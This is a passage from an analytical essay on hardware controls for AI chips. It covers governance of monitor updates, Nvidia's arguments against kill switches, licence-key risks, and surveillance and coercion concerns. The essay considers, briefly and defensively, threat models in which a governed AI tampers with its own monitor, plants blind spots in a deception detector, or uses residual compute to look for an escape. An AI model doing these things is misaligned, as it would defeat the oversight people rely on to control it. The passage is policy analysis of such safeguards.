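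Petrie and Aarne's update check counts signatures on the finished firmware, regardless of who or what wrote it. A throttle's governance would have to add rules about who can write, review and approve updates. An operator could bar the governed model and closely related models from changing the monitor, use another developer's model for review, and let only people approve a release. The ban has to cover the tools that build the monitor as well, because a tampered compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean, as Ken Thompson explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

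Formal proof reduces the need to trust the author. AI agents helped to verify the xv6 kernel, but nobody has to trust them or read their whole proof, because a much smaller program checks it. People still have to read the statement of what was proved. If an AI wrote that statement and left out one way of starting a job, the proof would be valid but the monitor would still have a gap.

Formal proof suits small parts that can be specified exactly, such as the signature check, but not a neural network that recognises deception. If the governed AI or a related model produced the network's training examples, the network might learn that model's blind spots. Test cases that people write and keep away from both the network and the governed AI would be the best available check for this problem.

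### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* set out the main objections to remote control of chips in August 2025. The US Congress was considering location checks for exported chips at the time. Heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reported that China's internet regulator had accused Nvidia of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its accelerators. The allegations centred on the H20, a version made for China. Nvidia denied the accusation and argued that such controls should never exist.

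Nvidia's main technical argument is that a built-in switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security has several layers, so that no one flaw can shut a system down. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made users less confident in their systems' security.

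A licensing scheme can fail at a single point in two ways: an attacker can unlock all the chips or shut them all down. Stealing the signing keys allows only the first, because the keys only produce permissions. Shutting the chips down requires destroying the keys or cutting off the authoriser. If chips had 12-hour licences, an attack that disabled the authoriser for a day would stop all of them. If a throttle instead acts on signed stop orders, a thief with its key could stop honest users' work. Shared keys, backups and longer licences reduce these risks, though a longer licence also lets a governed AI run for longer after the authoriser refuses to renew it.

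In an April 2025 report, published before Nvidia's post, the hardware-governance researchers Petrie and Aarne called for an open design without backdoors and for approval by several parties, so that no one party could impose excessive restrictions. These measures answer the objection to secret controls but not Nvidia's objection to controls that the user cannot refuse, because a compliance throttle would be useless if the user could refuse it.

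Nvidia is also more like a key-holder than the post suggests. It signs the firmware for its chips, so a stolen firmware key is already a danger to every customer. The important difference is that customers can keep computing if they decline a firmware update, but not if they lack a licence.

Another reply is to keep the licensing rules narrow. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic systems and casino machines among the machines that use its GPUs, but a rule need not cover them all. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. However, a hospital that rents computing from a data centre would still depend on the licence.

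CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's point-by-point defence of the US bill, also relies on the mechanism being narrow. It argues that a location check can run as transparent software under the owner's control and, unlike the Clipper Chip, could not slow a chip or read its data. The group also says the bill forbids kill switches, although the text it quotes shows only that the bill does not *require* them. More importantly for throttles, the group agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have kill switches, so its defence of location checks does not support an off-switch.

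According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), some technology-policy experts feared that location tracking could eventually bring more intrusive controls on the chip. Later events give this fear some support. In its 2025 post, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with "optional software features, controlled by the user". Its fleet-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when Nvidia described it that December. Neoclouds outside the United States must now use it, which Stanciuc describes as part of a shift away from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

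The software is still far from a kill switch. Nvidia describes the program on the customer's machine as read-only, and customers can inspect its source code. Nvidia's case shows that a company can move from voluntary to compulsory monitoring within a year, but it doesn't show that a kill switch will follow.

### Surveillance and coercion

The Clipper Chip is a better comparison for the monitor, which may read an accelerator's memory, than for the off-switch alone, since a licence check needs no access to a user's data. Regulators could use the same update process to add a check for forbidden training or a search for political writing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that careless designs could help governments expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity, and calls for limits on how third parties get information and act on it. One such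 limit would be a fixed circuit that lets the monitor report only whether a job complies. No update could then make the monitor send out a user's documents, though a hostile rule could still reveal, through the verdict, who was working on what.

A government that held the only licence key could coerce others without reading any of their data, by threatening to shut down the computers of a foreign country's hospitals or of a newspaper that criticised it. If each licence needed signatures from three of five governments, no single government could block one, but any three acting together could.

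Petrie and Aarne discuss a stronger protection, a minimum version of the rules that nobody can revoke. It would restrict the accelerator's performance, but a user could fall back on it whatever the signers decided. They acknowledge that the right level is hard to choose and that nobody could repair a flaw in this version without the user's cooperation.

A guaranteed minimum speed has another drawback in a throttle on an AI, because the chip cannot distinguish a persecuted user from a dangerous agent. If every accelerator kept at least a tenth of its speed, the company's 64 would together still do the work of about six. The capacity that would let a newspaper keep publishing would also let an agent keep looking for a way to escape.
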